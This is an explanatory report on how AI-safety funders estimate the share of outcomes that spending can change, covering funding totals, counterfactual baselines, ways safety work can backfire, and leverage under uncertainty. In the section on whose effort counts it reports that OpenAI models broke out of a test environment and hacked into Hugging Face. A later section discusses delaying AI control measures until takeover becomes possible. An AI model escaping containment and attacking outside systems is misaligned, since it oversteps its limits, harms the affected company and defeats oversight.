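# How funders model the share of AI outcomes that safety spending can change

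## Three kinds of future and the money meant to change them

AI safety spending pays for research, policy work and training that aim to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Anyone deciding how much to give, or how soon, needs a view on whether the money can change the outcome. A short appendix note in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) offers simple terms for discussing this. The paper presents a mathematical model of how fast funders should spend, and the note explains how users should set one of the model's inputs.

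The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The note sorts possible futures into three worlds:

- In World A, AGI certainly goes well, whatever "we" do.
- In World B, AGI might go well, and our effort changes the probability that it does.
- In World C, AGI certainly goes badly, whatever we do.

"We" means the funders whose spending the model describes. So World A includes futures where companies and governments do the hard work on their own and the funders aren't needed.

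Cook and Corlouer let each user decide what "going well" means. The usual choice, used from here on, is that AGI arrives without an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. By this standard, a future in which people survive but live rather badly under AI counts as a success, though it might fail a more demanding one.

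Their advice on the input is short. Users should enter only what they believe about World B and leave the other two worlds out.

### Putting the worlds into one number

A funder cannot know which world it lives in, so it gives each one a probability. Call these p_A, p_B and p_C; they add up to 1. Call the probability of success within World B Q, which depends on how much effort people make. Success is certain in World A and impossible in World C, which gives

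P(success) = p_A + p_B·Q

This equation follows from Cook and Corlouer's definitions, though they do not write it down. If a funder assigns a probability of 20% to World A, 50% to World B and 30% to World C, and thinks World B has a 16% chance of turning out well with current effort, then the funder's overall probability of success is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.28.

The example also shows the mistake the advice is meant to prevent. One of the model's inputs is the probability of success if AGI arrived this year. The correct input is 16%, but this funder could easily enter 28%, their estimate of the overall chance. To get 16%, the funder subtracts the 20 points of success that come regardless from the 28%, then divides the remaining 8 by the 50% chance that effort matters.

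Effort can at worst leave Q at 0 and at best raise it to 1, so the overall probability of success must lie between p_A and p_A + p_B, which equals 1 − p_C. For the funder above, the range is 20% to 70%. Cook and Corlouer describe these limits loosely, as stretching the success curve so that it sits above the probability of success in World A and below the probability in World C. Taken literally, that means above 1 and below 0. The sensible reading is that the curve lies between p_A and 1 − p_C.

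They also point out that squeezing the curve into this narrower range does not change which spending schedule is best, because it multiplies every schedule's score by the same p_B and adds the same p_A. A schedule that brings Q to 0.18 beats one that brings it to 0.16 whether p_B is 0.5 or 0.05. This holds only if the three probabilities are the same whatever year AGI arrives. Someone who thinks that AGI in 2028 would mostly mean World C, while AGI in 2045 would mostly mean World B, has to weight those years differently, and the best schedule may well change.

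The size of the gain does depend on p_B. Going from 0.16 to 0.18 adds one percentage point to the overall probability of success if p_B is 0.5, but only a tenth of a point if p_B is 0.05. That is a big difference to a donor who could give the money to something else.

Donors who make such comparisons usually work with expected value: they multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. If a grant has a one-in-ten chance of raising the probability of success by one percentage point, and otherwise has no effect, its expected gain is a tenth of a percentage point. Because the numbers are this small, people in the field count in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The expected gain from this grant is ten basis points.

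The marginal effect of spending is how much a small increase in spending changes the probability of success. If p_A and p_B stay fixed, it equals p_B times the change in Q. Suppose, hypothetically, that another $100 million would raise Q from 0.160 to 0.162. If p_B is 0.5, the probability of success rises by 0.001, or ten basis points, at $10 million per basis point. If p_B is 0.05, the same research, with the same effect on Q, costs $100 million per basis point.

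### Who pays for AI safety

For most of its history the field ran on fairly little money. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute was a landmark in 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy then became the main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed more than $330 million in August 2026 alone.

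The August figure, $352 million, comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). According to the same post, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of the 2026 money will be spent in 2027 or later, because the grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

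The best overview of the other philanthropic funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder, and it describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
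| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with donors in several countries | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New joint grant round for several donors | 0 | 45 |
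| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 |

The rows add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than a threefold rise, but its exact size is doubtful. The 2026 column is largely plans and targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling for all its work, including animal welfare. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. Even Coefficient's 2025 row is higher than its own figure of $351 million, because Manifund adds up two public grant lists whose coverage differs from that of Coefficient's figure. These problems make it hard to be more precise about the 2026 total than "somewhere between one and two billion dollars."

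The OpenAI Foundation's row is the hardest to estimate. The foundation has held a 26% stake in OpenAI since the company's 2025 restructuring. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values the stake at around $130 billion and reports a plan to give at least $1 billion this year. Most of that is for purposes such as disease research and community programs. The relevant part is called "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million of resilience grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list of them. Manifund's $250 million estimate is based on that. For comparison, the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024.

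A few very rich people fund these organizations. Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are by far the most important. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz also gave $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, gave $34 million. If the couple changed their minds about AI, more than half of the philanthropic total would be in doubt.

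Governments also fund this work, though Britain does so on a smaller scale. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release. Its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain existing operations. In October 2026, the government pledged an additional £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the increase just before the annual budget, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry's trade association, techUK, lists the same sum in the final package. Spread evenly over the four years of the earlier plan, the new money would bring the institute's funding to £90 million a year, though the government may well spend it faster.

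The AI laboratories contribute to outside research, often alongside governments. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems act as their makers intend, has over £27 million for some 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* credits £5.6 million of that to OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, rather than cash. These sums exclude what the laboratories spend on their own safety teams, which is a serious gap in any total for the field because much of the technical work happens inside those companies.

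### How much, and when

A funder has two decisions to make. One is how much to spend on AI safety in total, rather than on other causes. Tuna and Moskovitz, for example, have so far given the largest share of their money to global health, including work on malaria and clean water. Here p_B matters directly, because it scales down whatever the AI grants achieve but not what the malaria grants achieve. Cook and Corlouer's model starts from money that funders have already set aside for AI, and they say it gives no guidance on trading AI off against other goals. The economist Charles Jones addresses total spending in a 2025 model, in which φ, the fraction of existential risk that unlimited spending would eliminate, plays a role similar to that of p_B.

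Funders also have to decide when to spend. Money they hold back can earn a return and pay for more work later, but it does no good if AGI arrives first. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated that the funders they considered were together spending at most 3% of their AI safety capital each year, which they thought was too slow. Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million across all causes in fiscal 2025, roughly 3% of the $21 billion fortune that Forbes India reports. Tuna has since told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the couple is approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune.

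Holding money also has risks. Cook and Corlouer's model started from $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Of that, $17 billion belonged to the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed within weeks of the model's publication.

Coefficient Giving favors spending quickly, for two main reasons. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. Coefficient also expects many new donors, and wants organizations to have grown enough by then to use the money well. In September 2026 The Next Web reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth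 of that each year would come to $37 billion, twenty times the 2026 total for AI safety. The amount available depends heavily on how the two companies' stock-market listings go, and plenty of the money will go to other causes.

The money may also prove hard to spend. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and very few people who can find and check projects for them. It says a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage, but Coefficient's own account of its expansion also names staff time as the main constraint.

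Experience will do little to correct a funder who gets either decision wrong. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction happens at most once, so there are no past cases to learn from. If no catastrophe comes, it is still very hard to tell whether the grants prevented one or the world was safe all along. In the note's terms, a good outcome looks the same to people in World A as it does to people in World B.

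## Whose effort counts, how much of it, and compared with what

Cook and Corlouer use the phrase "regardless of what we do" for both World A and World C, but it has no definite meaning on its own. A government might save a future that no single donor could, and $100 billion might save one that $10 billion would not. "Regardless" also implies a comparison with the effort that people would make anyway. So to estimate p_B, a funder has to specify the actor, the range of effort available to that actor, and what would happen without it.

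The effort that would happen anyway is the baseline. Call the highest total that the actor could bring about the ceiling. Each future then belongs to a class according to how it turns out with and without the added effort:

- In World A, AGI goes well at the baseline and at every level up to the ceiling.
- In World B, AGI goes badly at the baseline but well at some higher level within the ceiling.
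- In World C, AGI goes badly at every level from the baseline to the ceiling.

This is stricter than Cook and Corlouer's wording, which mentions neither a baseline nor a ceiling. It assumes that the future and the amount of effort together determine the outcome, but that the funder doesn't know which future it is in. Q is then the share of World B futures that a given amount of effort would save.

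### Ten futures

Imagine ten equally likely futures that differ in how much total safety spending they need to go well. Two need none. Another six need $2 billion, $5 billion, $8 billion, $20 billion, $50 billion and $200 billion respectively. The last two go badly no matter how much is spent. These figures are made up, and the real ones are unknown.

Suppose the world would spend $3 billion anyway, and the actor could raise that to $10 billion. Three futures go well at the baseline, the extra money saves two more, and five stay out of reach. If the actor could raise spending to $100 billion instead, the futures that need $20 billion and $50 billion would move from World C to World B, even though nothing about AI would be different.

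| Baseline | Ceiling | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $10 billion | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| $3 billion | $100 billion | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| $0 | $10 billion | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The third row is for someone who asks what would happen if nobody spent anything. This is probably closest to what Cook and Corlouer mean, since their "we" covers all the funders in the model. The $3 billion of current spending has already saved one of the three World B futures, so Q is one third and the overall probability of success is 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 30%. The first row gives the same 30%, all of it from World A, with Q at zero. Either row works on its own, but a funder who takes p_A and p_B from the first row and Q from the third wrongly gets about 37%, because the $2 billion future is then counted twice.

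The last row shows a donor with $1 billion. Acting alone, this donor changes nothing, because the next future needs a total of $5 billion. If a second donor also gives $1 billion, the total reaches $5 billion and that future goes well. Each donor can then truthfully say that, given the other's gift, their own made the difference. Both are counting the same ten percentage points, so adding up donors' shares doesn't give the influenceable share for the whole field. Real donors don't know where the thresholds are, so a small gift has a small chance of crossing one, but adding up their shares still involves double counting.

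This applies to AI companies too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people then called on individual companies to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives a rough guess that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. It argues that even this is optimistic, because the company's staff would probably move to competitors, and if the most careful company stopped, it would lose its influence. The post urges companies to declare support for a coordinated slowdown instead, preferably led by the government. A future that needs slower progress to go well may therefore be in World C for one company but in World B for all of them together.

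### Futures that effort makes worse

A future can go well or badly without the added effort, and well or badly with it. Worlds A, B and C cover only three of these four combinations. The fourth, which this report calls World D, contains futures that would go well without the added effort but go badly because of it.

Researchers in causal inference, the study of what causes what, have long used a four-way division of this kind. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from the social science network EGAP, is a good introduction. In many experiments, some people don't follow their assignment. Always-takers get the treatment whichever group they are in, and never-takers refuse it in either group. Compliers do what they are assigned to do, and defiers do the opposite.

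Epidemiologists have a closer parallel, because they sort people by what happens to them rather than by what they agree to take. *Sufficient component cause simulations* lists the four types. A "doomed" person gets the disease with or without some exposure, and an "immune" person gets it in neither case. For a "causal" type the exposure brings the disease on, and for a "preventive" type it keeps the disease away. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. If extra safety effort is the exposure and catastrophe is the disease, the classes line up like this:

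| Future | Without the added effort | With it | In experiments | In epidemiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | well | well | always-taker | immune |
| World B | badly | well | complier | preventive |
| World C | badly | badly | never-taker | doomed |
| World D | well | badly | defier | causal |

In both fields, the labels hold only for a particular setting. In epidemiology, a person's type depends on the exposure, the outcome and the period of observation. In experiments, it can depend on the form of encouragement, such as when a phone call replaces a cash payment, in EGAP's example. The kind of effort therefore matters to funders as well as the amount, because regulation might save a future that no amount of technical research would.

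The parallel also shows how hard it is to measure World D. In one of EGAP's examples, 90 of the 100 people assigned to a treatment take it, and so do 10 of the 100 people assigned to go without. If there are no defiers, the 10 who take it in the second group must be always-takers and the 10 who refuse it in the first group must be never-takers, which leaves 80% compliers. But the same counts fit a population of 90% compliers and 10% defiers. The data determine only the difference between the shares of compliers and defiers, which is 80 percentage points in both cases.

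*Instrumental Variables* (2014) states that researchers cannot, in general, work out the four shares without an extra restriction, usually the assumption that there are no defiers. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) explains that without this assumption, the standard estimate is a weighted difference between the treatment's effect on compliers and its effect on defiers. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) gives an admittedly extreme example, with data that suggest equal thirds of compliers, always-takers and never-takers. Without the assumption, the data also fit a population with one third defiers and two thirds compliers, and the effect of the policy under study could be anything from fully harmful to fully beneficial.

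For a funder, the corresponding difference is p_B − p_D, the change in the probability of success when effort rises from the baseline to the ceiling, if reaching the ceiling saves everything in World B. A rise of five percentage points could mean that p_B is 5% and p_D is zero, or that p_B is 25% and p_D is 20%. In the second case, finding out which grants do the damage would be worth far more than raising extra money. Funders have only one future, so they can't measure this difference by random assignment, as experimenters can with hundreds of people.

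Cook and Corlouer assume that more preparedness always raises the chance of success, which excludes World D from their model. In the discussion of the model, one reader felt that spending the model's recommended amount would be a terrible idea, and wondered whether much higher spending might do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste. If that is right, some futures go badly with no money, well with a moderate amount and badly with a lot. Such a future belongs to World B when no spending is compared with a moderate budget, and to World D when a moderate budget is compared with a huge one.

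Safety work can do harm in many other ways, and Schmied (2026) lists those he takes seriously in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. They include bad regulation, activism that turns people against the cause, work that creates a false sense of security, and attempts to control AI that make it hostile. Safety work may also speed up AI. Schmied can point to a precedent for this, since people worried about safety helped bring about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether some of his other entries count as harms depends on how success is defined. For instance, if AI systems have interests that matter morally, controlling them could make a surviving world worse without making survival less likely.

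Schmied would put the chance that the field has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, a loosely held view. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks that the more of these considerations people take into account, the closer the odds come to even. One reason Karnofsky gives in *Quotes*, a collection on this subject, is that he worries about the wrong humans taking over as well as AI, and reducing one danger can increase the other. Neither man is estimating p_D, since someone could be 60% sure that safety work helps on balance and still think that it changes the outcome in only 3% of futures.

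### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the most sustained argument that safety work belongs in World D. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall before she reaches the top. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. They argue that you shouldn't give it to her, because she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

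Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

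It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle in which reasonable-looking premises lead to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. They ask critics which premise they want to reject.

The position Cappelen and colleagues call Optimism rejects the first premise. The optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Fewer disasters wouldn't be enough, because a longer wait for the next one means a more powerful AI when it comes. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect control requires great precision, which destruction doesn't. Using AI to improve safety doesn't reassure them either, because if AI's power to protect and power to harm grow together, chance fluctuations will sooner or later put harm ahead.

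These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they come from analogies with darts and superheroes, and they don't make failure certain. Suppose that without extra safety work a failure is certain and has a 10% chance of being an existential catastrophe. With extra work, the chance of a failure drops to 50%, but a failure comes later and has a 15% chance of being existential. The risk of existential catastrophe falls from 10% to 7.5%. If the later failure had a 30% chance of being existential, the risk would rise to 15%. Whether extra work lowers or raises the risk is an empirical question, and the first premise settles it in advance by assuming that safety work never prevents the failure.

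Mitigation could make the second premise false, since a higher fall need not be worse if there is a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation measures face the same obstacles as other safety measures and may also change when failures happen. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average timing is the same, but the average damage is 34 units. So a measure that spreads out the timing of failures can do harm even if it doesn't delay them on average.

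This reply has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, and they accept that handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall both less likely and less severe, could be a great idea. They also note that once a fall is high enough to kill, extra height makes no difference. They doubt that AI has such a threshold, since it could do things worse than killing everyone. But for a funder who counts only whether an existential catastrophe occurs, the threshold exists, and the argument applies only below it.

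According to the last group of replies, Holism, safety measures do make the first failure worse, but they shouldn't be judged by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give a good example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, but you clearly should. They answer that AI differs because later disasters aren't certain and because early accidents might reduce the chance of later ones. They concede that such cases need careful thought.

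Another holist hopes to learn from a serious first failure. The philosophers reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That works only if every climb starts from the ground, but AI developers keep their computers and knowledge after an accident, and next year's system is more powerful. Without safety work, then, the likely result is a small failure now and a big one later, unless the small one makes people stop or become much more careful. The whole argument depends on how people react to early failures, and the philosophers say little about that.

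### Effort that takes the place of other effort

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post from September 2026, is about this reaction and describes two ways extra safety work may achieve less than it appears to.

AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for some safety work, because accidents hurt their brand and invite lawsuits and regulation. They will spend on safety until another dollar of it brings them no more profit than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. If a charity pays for work that a company would have bought, the company can spend its own money on something else, and the charity's contribution is close to zero.

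The other works like a thermostat. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces visible accidents, and awareness then fades. A grant that prevents such accidents may therefore replace effort that the accidents would have provoked.

With a baseline of $3 billion, a funder who adds $7 billion expects to reach $10 billion and save two of the ten futures. If others cut 50 cents for each dollar added, the total reaches only $6.5 billion and the money saves one. If they cut a full dollar, the total stays at $3 billion and the funder's World B is empty. If the grants make AI look so safe that others cut two dollars for each dollar added, a gift of $2 billion reduces the total to $1 billion, and the future that needed $2 billion goes badly. That future would have gone well without the gift, so it belongs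 in World D, even though the grants paid for good research. To classify a future correctly, a funder has to compare what everyone would do if the grant were made with what everyone would do if it were not.

The post lists several exceptions to its argument. One is work that companies have little reason to buy and that has little effect on visible accidents, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify an international treaty. Philanthropists rich enough to pay for more safety than the thermostat would produce could also make a difference, as could people inside companies who care about extinction and won't settle for hiding the symptoms. Finally, the thermostat stops working once AI can take over the world, because inadequate safety then leads to a takeover rather than a warning.

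That last exception leads the author to suggest that if safety is likely to be inadequate when that time comes, the best hope may be an accident big enough to produce a treaty but small enough to survive. Work that prevents such accidents could then be harmful, though the author thinks only slightly, because smaller accidents might have prompted people to do the same safety work anyway. Because of this possible harm, the author leans against companies yet using AI control, meaning measures that stop an AI from doing damage even if it is trying to. The author thinks companies should start using these measures when AI could take over without them.

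Some replacement of this kind surely happens. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a discussion of risks of extreme suffering, one contributor similarly argues that developers would try the obvious techniques even if the safety community didn't exist, because everybody wants AI to do what they ask. But the contributor, who has one particular type of AGI in mind, expects those techniques to produce an AI whose aims are only vaguely related to what people want. The baseline therefore includes the obvious part of the work but not the harder part.

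It is much less clear that replacement is complete. The thermostat responds to how safe AI looks, which the author points out can be very different from how safe it is. The response can also be slow and uneven, which matters if AGI is only a few years away. The author believes that the Hugging Face incident greatly strengthened companies' incentives to invest in safety, but offers no figures. A Platformer column written soon after the incident found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. A single column is weak evidence against the thermostat, but the evidence for the thermostat is no stronger.

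The suggestion to hold back control measures looks like a bad bet. It requires people to know when AI is about to become capable of taking over, and the author admits not knowing when that will be or how long the measures take to put in place. Waiting too long could allow a takeover, while the benefit is a somewhat better chance of a treaty.

The author's preferred alternative is political advocacy, but technology companies can offset that too by lobbying more. The author expects advocates to keep an advantage because they have the truth on their side and the public distrusts the companies. That may be right, but many well-funded industries have held off critics who had both advantages.

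### One funder or many

If other people respond to a grant, a funder has to predict their responses as well as the technology. Cook and Corlouer avoid this by assuming that one funder controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* likewise models all donors to AI safety research as choosing their spending rate collectively.

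A reviewer of Cook and Corlouer's model thought the approach largely right for someone who can allocate the whole field's budget, provided that AI developers and others behave the same way whatever that person does. Finding the best plan is then an optimization problem. Someone who controls only part of the budget is playing a game, in the mathematical sense, because their best choice depends on what the other players do, and those players may respond to it. Games become unmanageable much sooner than optimization problems do as modelers add realistic details. The reviewer's own work reached different conclusions, partly because it treated the timing of spending as a simple game.

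Cook accepted this as a fair point. The project had started with a narrower field, preventing extreme suffering caused by AI, which has roughly one large funder. He still thought the assumption worked well enough for AI risk as a whole, because the funders share a goal and because he doubted that their work changed AI companies' behavior much. The equilibrium argument challenges the second reason. If companies do cut back on safety when charities pay for it, treating their behavior as fixed will make the charities' money look more effective than it is.

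The first reason has also weakened. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Coefficient's planners can still treat the field's budget as roughly their own, but that approximation is poor for a donor with $1 million. If that donor funds a project that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, the effect of the gift is whatever Coefficient does with the $1 million it saves.

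## Why the probability of catastrophe does not show how much can be changed

People who worry about AI often sum up their view as a probability of catastrophe, but this number does not show how much good safety spending could do. A funder who puts it at 50% might think that half of all futures go well regardless of effort and the other half go badly regardless. Then p_A and p_C are both 0.5, and more effort would change nothing. Another funder with the same 50% might think that every future is in World B and that current effort gives a Q of 0.5. In that case, more effort could in principle lower the probability of catastrophe by up to 50 percentage points. Any value of p_B between 0 and 1 is also compatible with a 50% probability of catastrophe.

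The probability of catastrophe sets an upper limit on what safety spending can achieve, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. A funder who puts the risk at 2% can expect to reduce it by at most two percentage points. Astral Codex Ten has argued that a probability doesn't have to describe how much its holder knows. It also doesn't describe how much of the risk anyone can remove.

### Forethought's argument

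*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, tries to use uncertainty about an outcome to infer how far people can change it. Forethought credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt and the mathematics to Carlo Leonardo Attubato.

Suppose you are campaigning to get a bill through a city council. In one case, the council members are undecided and will use their own judgment. In the other, the mayor has probably made up her mind and most members will follow her, but you don't know which side she is on. You give the bill even odds in both cases, but lobbying the members looks much more promising in the first.

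Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) splits the value of the future into surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and flourishing, which is how good the future will be if humanity survives. The 2026 piece simplifies flourishing by assuming that a surviving civilization either reaches a mostly great future or doesn't.

In a thought experiment with millions of civilizations at roughly our stage of technology, some meet a catastrophe and a certain fraction of the rest flourish. Nobody knows that fraction, so Forethought describes its beliefs with a probability distribution over it. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with almost no information, which gives values near 0 and 1 more weight than a flat distribution would. A flat distribution makes a fraction below one in 10,000 about a thousand times less likely than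 one between 45% and 55%, which is a strong claim for someone with almost no information. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is about ten times less likely.

Forethought then considers what could make the fraction high or low. If the value of a future is the product of many independent factors, one bad factor can ruin it, so few civilizations flourish. Progress might also reinforce itself, because good methods of inquiry lead to better beliefs, which expose flaws in the methods. A civilization past some threshold would then be almost sure to flourish, but no one knows how many get past it. Forethought puts most of its probability near zero, some in the middle, and perhaps a small peak near one.

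The next step narrows the group to copies of our own civilization that differ only in ways we wouldn't notice. This could push the fraction toward 0 or 1, because near-identical copies will nearly all share the same fate if that fate is mostly fixed by our stage. But Forethought thinks our civilization's fate looks unusually undecided. We aren't obviously heading for a narrow-minded world government or a breakdown of cooperation, but we are hardly well organized either. On balance, Forethought makes its distribution somewhat less extreme, though it still puts only about 10% on fractions between 0.1 and 0.95. Its view that our fate is undecided rests only on an impression, which people in a civilization bound to fail might well share.

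Forethought uses this narrower fraction, here called q, as a guide to how much difference effort can make. It assumes that a given amount of effort shifts the log-odds of success equally from any starting point, which would make the gain from a little more effort proportional to q(1 − q).

### Two funders who both say 50%

The same calculation works for AI catastrophe if q is the true fraction of futures like ours that avoid one at the baseline level of effort. Leverage here means q(1 − q), which is highest, at 0.25, when q is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when q is 1% or 99%.

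A funder who doesn't know q has to average the leverage over everything q might be. If m is the mean of the funder's beliefs about q, then

average leverage = m(1 − m) − variance of q

For a given mean, more uncertainty about q lowers the average leverage. Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, illustrate this. When the two parameters are equal, the mean is 0.5. Small values put most of the weight near 0 and 1, while large values put it near 0.5. If both parameters equal a, the variance is 1/(4(2a + 1)), which gives 0.179 for Beta(0.2, 0.2) and 0.023 for Beta(5, 5). Subtracting each variance from 0.25 gives an average leverage of 0.071 for the first and 0.227 for the second.

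| Belief about q (mean 0.5 in every row) | Weight between 0.1 and 0.9 | Average leverage | Loss compared with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| q is exactly 0.5 | 100% | 0.250 | none |
| Beta(5, 5) | over 99% | 0.227 | 9% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 59% | 0.125 | 50% |
| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 33% | 0.071 | 71% |
| q is either 0 or 1 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The funder with the Beta(5, 5) belief and the funder with the Beta(0.2, 0.2) belief both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Suppose that a $100 million program would raise the odds of success by 1% in every future. The first funder would expect the program to raise the probability of success by about 23 basis points, at $4.4 million per basis point. The second would expect a gain of only about 7, at $14 million each.

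A belief that q is near 0 or 1 is easy to confuse with a belief that the future will be either terrible or wonderful. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* addresses the second belief. It describes a popular story in which powerful AI either kills everyone or leads to something like utopia, and rejects it because the author expects a future of compromises between many parties. Someone could fully accept that story and still think the two endings are about equally likely, which would make their q about 0.5.

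Forethought's distribution for flourishing has a loss of about 60%, between the losses for the Jeffreys prior and Beta(0.2, 0.2). Forethought expects a smaller loss for survival, so that accounting for both losses makes work on survival look about twice as promising, relative to work on flourishing, as it did before. That implies a loss for survival of roughly 20%. Forethought was struck by how small these losses are. They are small compared with our uncertainty about how much a given amount of effort changes the odds, an effect that Forethought says varies enormously from problem to problem.

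### From flourishing to catastrophe

Some of the reasoning works better for catastrophe than for flourishing. One reader of *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* objected that futures are too varied to divide into two outcomes, since they range from stagnation on Earth to the settlement of many galaxies. The objection is fair for flourishing, because any line between "mostly great" futures and the rest is rather arbitrary. An existential catastrophe is closer to a yes-or-no event, though a slow loss of human control over the world would be harder to classify.

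The shape of a funder's beliefs about q may also matter more when the mean of q is 50% than when it is 2%. With a mean of 2%, the average leverage can't exceed 0.02 whatever the shape. With a mean of 50%, it can be anything from zero to 0.25, and the probability of catastrophe isn't enough to determine where in that range it falls.

Forethought's smaller penalty for survival is harder to apply here. It is based on the idea that we know more about survival than about flourishing. Humanity has come close to nuclear disaster, which suggests that survival isn't guaranteed. We can also easily imagine surviving, for instance if technology mostly stops at today's level and advances only with great care.

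These points are reasonable for survival in general, but they are weak evidence about AI. A nuclear near miss doesn't show whether advanced AI will be hard to control, and a future in which nobody builds much more powerful AI doesn't show how often people survive building it. Forethought's examples of extreme views are that AI takeover could prove as easy to avert as the millennium bug, and that anyone who builds superintelligent AI dooms us all. Someone torn between those two views has a belief much closer to Beta(0.2, 0.2) than to Beta(5, 5). A 20% penalty therefore looks too small for AI alone. A 50% penalty, as with the Jeffreys prior, seems a more sensible guess.

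### Which uncertainty to spread out

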